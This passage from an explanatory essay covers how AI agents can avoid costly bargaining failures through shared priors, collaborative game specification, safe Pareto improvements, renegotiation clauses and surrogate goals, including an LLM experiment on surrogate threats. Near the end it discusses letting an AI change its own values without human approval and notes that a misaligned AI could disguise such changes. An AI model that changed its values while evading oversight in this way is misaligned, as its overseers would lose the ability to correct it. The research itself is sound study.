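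Torges models the developers' own choice as a game of Bach or Stravinsky. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can see its choice and adapt. In a close race, they choose at about the same time and may fail to match. If they release new versions repeatedly, each may accept some early failures in the hope that the other will give way. Once they have settled on a common rule, neither gains by departing from it, so Torges expects such agreements to need little enforcement. This seems right for an agreement on one particular outcome, but it is less convincing for an agreement to deploy flexible agents, because a developer can do better by secretly deploying a rigid agent against a flexible one.

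Compatible rules could also emerge without an explicit agreement. Companies could enter their agents in joint tournaments, or regulators could require developers to test each new system against existing ones before release. Later developers would then adapt their systems to earlier ones, but this could encourage a race to deploy first and set the rules. Torges leaves open how far antitrust law would let competitors coordinate this way.

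### A shared method for setting priors

A narrower agreement could cover only how agents form certain beliefs. In the ransom case, the attacker and the Target disagreed about what probability the Target would assign to the threat being real. The simplest remedy would be for both agents to report their probabilities and use the average, but this gives them a reason to lie.

Suppose the attacker and the Target both privately believe there is a 60% chance of a real commitment, and the Target pays if the average of their reports is above 40%. If the attacker reports 60% and the Target reports 10%, the average falls to 35%, so the Target doesn't pay and saves $4 million. The attacker can respond by reporting 100%. If both exaggerate as much as they can, the reports are 0% and 100%, the average is always 50%, and the Target pays regardless of the evidence.

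Clifton suggests that the principals instead agree in advance on a *loss function*, a formula that measures how badly a probability fits a set of data. When a high-stakes case arises, both agents apply the formula to the data $H$ that both can see, and use the probability with the best fit:

$$p(H) = \arg\min_{p}\, L(p, H).$$

For example, suppose both agents can see records of 20 similar threats that the target refused, six of which the attacker carried out. Let $p$ be the probability that an attacker carries out a refused threat. A standard loss function is $L = -6\log p - 14\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.3$. At that estimate the target will refuse, and the attacker can work this out, so a committed attacker makes no threat. Neither agent has to report its beliefs, so neither can gain by misreporting them.

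The choice of formula still matters, especially when there are few data. If the agents have seen only three similar cases, and the attacker carried out the threat in one of them, the formula above gives 33% and the Target refuses. To avoid drawing strong conclusions from a small sample, a more cautious formula might add two imaginary cases in which the threat was carried out and two in which it wasn't. It gives 3/7, or about 43%, and the Target pays. Both formulas are reasonable, but the first favours companies that expect to receive threats and the second favours those that expect to make them. The principals now disagree about the formula instead of the prior, although they can at least settle this before they know the data. A formula also can't make up for data that fit several models equally well, such as a long record of small threats when the next one is very large.

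Agents could also try to talk until they agree on everything, but this becomes impractical as the number of questions grows. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how hard it is to reach agreement without the usual assumption of a common prior. Even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, its method takes time proportional to the number of tasks, which can be astronomically large in realistic settings. This is a reason to have agents agree only on how to estimate a few important quantities, such as the chance that a threat is real, and let them disagree about the rest.

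### Agreeing on a model of the situation

Agents may disagree about more than a single probability. The battery seller that names a final price and the buyer that expects to haggle have different models of the whole negotiation. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes that such agents first build a common model of the game and then use it to reach a deal.

He illustrates this with a "noisy" game of Chicken, in which each agent has a slightly different estimate of how much player 1 would gain if player 2 yields. If the gain is above a certain threshold, the total payoff is highest when player 2 yields; otherwise, it is highest when player 1 yields. By default, each agent does its part in the outcome that it estimates has the higher total. If player 1's estimate is above the threshold and player 2's is below it, each expects the other to yield and they crash, which happens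 a quarter of the time.

Under collaborative game specification, the agents report their estimates, average them and play the best equilibrium of the resulting game. Suppose player 1's estimate is 0.4 above the level and player 2's is 0.2 below it. By default they would crash. The average is 0.1 above the level, so player 2 yields and they avoid the crash.

But player 2 could report that its estimate is 0.6 below the level. The average would then be 0.1 below, and player 1 would have to yield. To discourage this, each agent refuses to cooperate if the other's report is too far from its own, in which case both return to their default behaviour. With a limit of 0.9, player 1 would refuse, because the two reports are 1.0 apart. Player 2 can still exaggerate by a smaller amount without triggering a refusal. If both exaggerate by the same amount in opposite directions, the average stays the same,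 but the gap between their reports grows and refusals become more common.

Some failures therefore remain, because two honest agents may have estimates further apart than the limit allows, and neither can tell this from a lie. The default behaviour is also most likely to fail in these cases, since estimates that are far apart usually fall on opposite sides of the level. A more generous limit would save more of these talks but also permit larger lies. In Clifton's simulations, the principals choose how much their agents exaggerate, and he set the limit by trial and error. He suggests that in practice, training would find the best value.

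A shared model can also be wrong. Clifton gives the example of agents that underestimate how often early-warning systems falsely report a nuclear launch. They might agree to put their weapons on sensitive triggers because their shared model implies that nobody will ever fire. Even an accurate model may predict conflict, for instance because one side can't commit to keeping its promises.

The developers face the same selection problems, since they have to agree on how to combine the reported models and which equilibrium to play in the combined game. Clifton's agents choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but another developer's agents might choose the most equal one. The developers also have to train their agents for similar situations, which amounts to choosing a common prior. Clifton acknowledges both problems and leaves open how much his method would help if developers don't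 coordinate.

### Safe Pareto improvements

With each of these remedies, the principals have to agree on something that affects who gets what, such as a set of weights or a formula. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this by leaving the original dispute in place and making its possible outcomes better. Let $p$ be the players' original strategies, and let $f$ be a change to those strategies. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if

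$$U_i(f(p)) \;\ge\; U_i(p) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } p,$$

and at least one player does strictly better in at least one case. Nobody has to predict which $p$ the players would have used. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it more. But 8 is more than the players' combined payoff in any other outcome, so both could gain if player 1 shared it.

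Before the game, the players sign a binding agreement that specifies what they will do after each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", for example, player 2 concedes and receives 3 from player 1. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

| What the players write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
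|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 writes "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 writes "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half of the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change the best choice for a player that maximises its expected payoff, so both should play as they would have before. If they would have crashed, they lose much less. If player 1 would have won, it still gets 5, and player 2 gets 3 instead of 1. Each player can sign even if it privately expects to win, and they never have to discuss who would have won.

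Most games don't have such a spare option. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can find improvements in more games if they can pay each other, and in almost any game that isn't purely competitive if they can also make contracts with an outside party, with terms that depend on what the players write. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to a third party that chooses which of two games others will play. For example, the operator of a marketplace for AI agents might be able to show that one set of rules is better than another without knowing which equilibrium the agents would reach under either.

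### Renegotiating after demands clash

Agents that can read each other's code may not need a joint agreement of this kind. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that keep their original demands but can *renegotiate* if those demands are incompatible.

Suppose two AIs have to divide 100, and the most unequal deals available are 60–40 splits. Each has locked in a demand for 60, and a conflict would leave each with 10. Each AI adds a clause to its program. If the demands clash and the other program has a similar clause, the programs compare lists of outcomes the AIs would accept instead of fighting. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome that is on both. Otherwise, the AIs fight as before.

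The AIs still have to decide what to put on their lists. If A insists on a 55–45 split and B on 45–55, the lists don't match and they again fail to agree. Researchers call this the *SPI selection problem*, where SPI stands for "safe Pareto improvement". DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. A's list should include every outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A at least 40. B's list should include every outcome that gives A exactly 40 and B at least 40. The lists overlap at 40 each, which leaves 20 unused, whereas a conflict would have destroyed 80. Each AI gets as much as it would have by conceding to the other's demand.

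Leaving 20 unused, though apparently wasteful, removes B's incentive to provoke a clash, because B gets no more from the fallback than from giving in to A's demand. If A were also willing to accept an even split, B could drop the outcomes A likes better from its own list and hold out for 50. Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers relies on the same principle.

The fallback could be the result of a simulated war rather than a fixed division. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that agents could agree to honour such a result instead of fighting a real war. This would suit the two optimistic states in the earlier example, each of which put its chance of victory at 70% and expected 55 from a war over territory worth 100. If both trusted the simulation, each would expect 70 from it, because neither would suffer the damage of fighting. They could agree to this without settling whose estimate was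 right. But they would have to agree on a simulator, and each might prefer one built on its own assumptions.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will be at least as well off, by its own estimate, if it adds the fallback outcomes to its list. The players don't need a common prior, and their beliefs about each other's programs can be wrong. The proof does need several other assumptions:

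- Each player is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Others respond to its program just as they would if the clause weren't there.
- Each player is certain that others won't withdraw outcomes from their lists because it has added the fallback to its own.
- The programs can read each other's code, including what the other would have done in different circumstances.
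- The players commit at the same time and know each other's payoffs.

The guarantee also gives each player only the payoff from the efficient deal that is worst for them. If a 90–10 split were possible in the example, the guaranteed payoff would fall from 40 to 10, which is no better than conflict. Players aren't guaranteed anything above this minimum, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that reasonable-seeming beliefs can keep them from ever getting more.

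### Surrogate goals

A company can adopt a surrogate goal without its opponent's agreement, but the opponent has to believe that the goal is real. In the ransom case, deleting the company's records would cost the attacker $3 million. The company could give its agent the extra goal of preventing the attacker from burning $3 million of the attacker's own money, and make this matter as much to the agent as protecting the records. The attacker can then threaten to burn its money instead. It is just as likely to be paid, and carrying out the threat still costs it $3 million. But if the agent refuses and the attacker burns the money, the company loses nothing, whereas it would have lost $10 million if its records had been deleted.

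So far the attacker has no reason to prefer the new threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making it slightly more attractive, for example by having the agent take a threat to burn $2.9 million as seriously as a threat to delete the records. A surrogate goal makes failed extortion harmless to the company, but it doesn't stop extortion, because the company still pays whenever it would have paid before.

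The main difficulty is credibility. Burning the attacker's money doesn't harm the company, so the company would like its agent to refuse to give in to that threat. If the attacker suspects this, it will go back to threatening the records. The agent therefore has to care about the surrogate goal even though the company doesn't.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can act on surrogate goals. They had GPT-4 generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. Each scenario has two versions, one with an ordinary threat and one with an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as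 the rumours would have cost. A model with the right surrogate goal should give in equally often in both versions.

Explaining the idea in the prompt did not work well, but two other methods worked much better. In one, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones. In the other, they split the task into three steps for GPT-4 and other models: decide whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. In the last step the model sees only the ordinary threat, so it can't reason that burning money would do its user no harm.

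The three-step method also had the smallest side effects. The researchers used 1,216 scenarios without threats to check whether the models had become too eager to stop people burning money in general. The models' behaviour changed by roughly 1% to 5% with the three-step method and by about 9% with fine-tuning.

The experiment used models that are now well out of date and let them only give in or refuse. The researchers also had to push some models to give in at all, because a model that refuses every threat would pass the test trivially. More importantly, they tested only the target, not whether an attacker would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threat, which must happen for the company to benefit.

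### How a safety net can raise demands

Making conflict cheaper can also make it more tempting to risk. In the earlier model of a commitment race, a clash left both AIs with nothing, so locking in a demand for 60 was worthwhile only if the probability $q$ that the other would also lock in was below 20%. Now suppose a renegotiation clause gives both AIs 40 after a clash, the same as an AI gets by giving way to a locked-in demand. Their average payoffs become

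$$\text{lock in: } 60(1-q) + 40q, \qquad \text{hold back: } 50(1-q) + 40q.$$

Locking in is now better for every $q$ below 1. Two AIs that would have held back and received 50 each may both lock in and get 40 each. The clause is a safe Pareto improvement for any given pair of demands, but the AIs can still end up worse off if it changes the demands they make. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's agreement doesn't have this effect, because it rescales every payoff instead of raising only the payoff from a clash.

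Higher demands would be more dangerous against an AI that has no such clause, because a clash would lead to a real conflict. An AI might therefore refuse to take part unless the other side can show that the clause hasn't made it demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines this condition in two ways. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part. Suppose an AI demands 60 from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known that its counterpart would opt out. It satisfies the first condition but violates the second.

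When developers should act depends on which condition matters. If a company gives its agent a surrogate goal first and then lets the agent decide how to bargain, the agent will care about the threats it faces and have a reason not to provoke them. If the company fixes the agent's demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will protect the company later, it has less reason to moderate those demands. Foreknowledge independence would therefore favour adopting surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments.

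### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda focuses on preventing developers and early AIs from accidentally ruling out safe Pareto improvements. For example, a developer might take the sensible precaution against misalignment of forbidding its AI to change its own values without human approval. But if a war cut the AI off from everyone who could approve the change, it could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. The exception would need careful wording, since an AI with bad intentions could describe other changes to its values as surrogate goals.

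The theory also needs work. Based on unpublished results, the Center thinks the agents may not have to commit simultaneously, but it has not yet checked this properly. It has also found a flaw in the published renegotiation algorithm, which offers its fallback even to counterparts that renegotiate more aggressively, so they have little to lose from being aggressive. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, though the Center has not confirmed it formally.

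The Center hopes to delegate some of these questions to AI research assistants, but has found current models "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context. This is an informal impression, and the Center is developing a benchmark to measure the ability properly. If the impression is right, today's models might not recognise an available safe Pareto improvement, or might reject it because they misunderstand the other side's incentives. The Center plans to test whether good explanations of the idea are enough to correct this.
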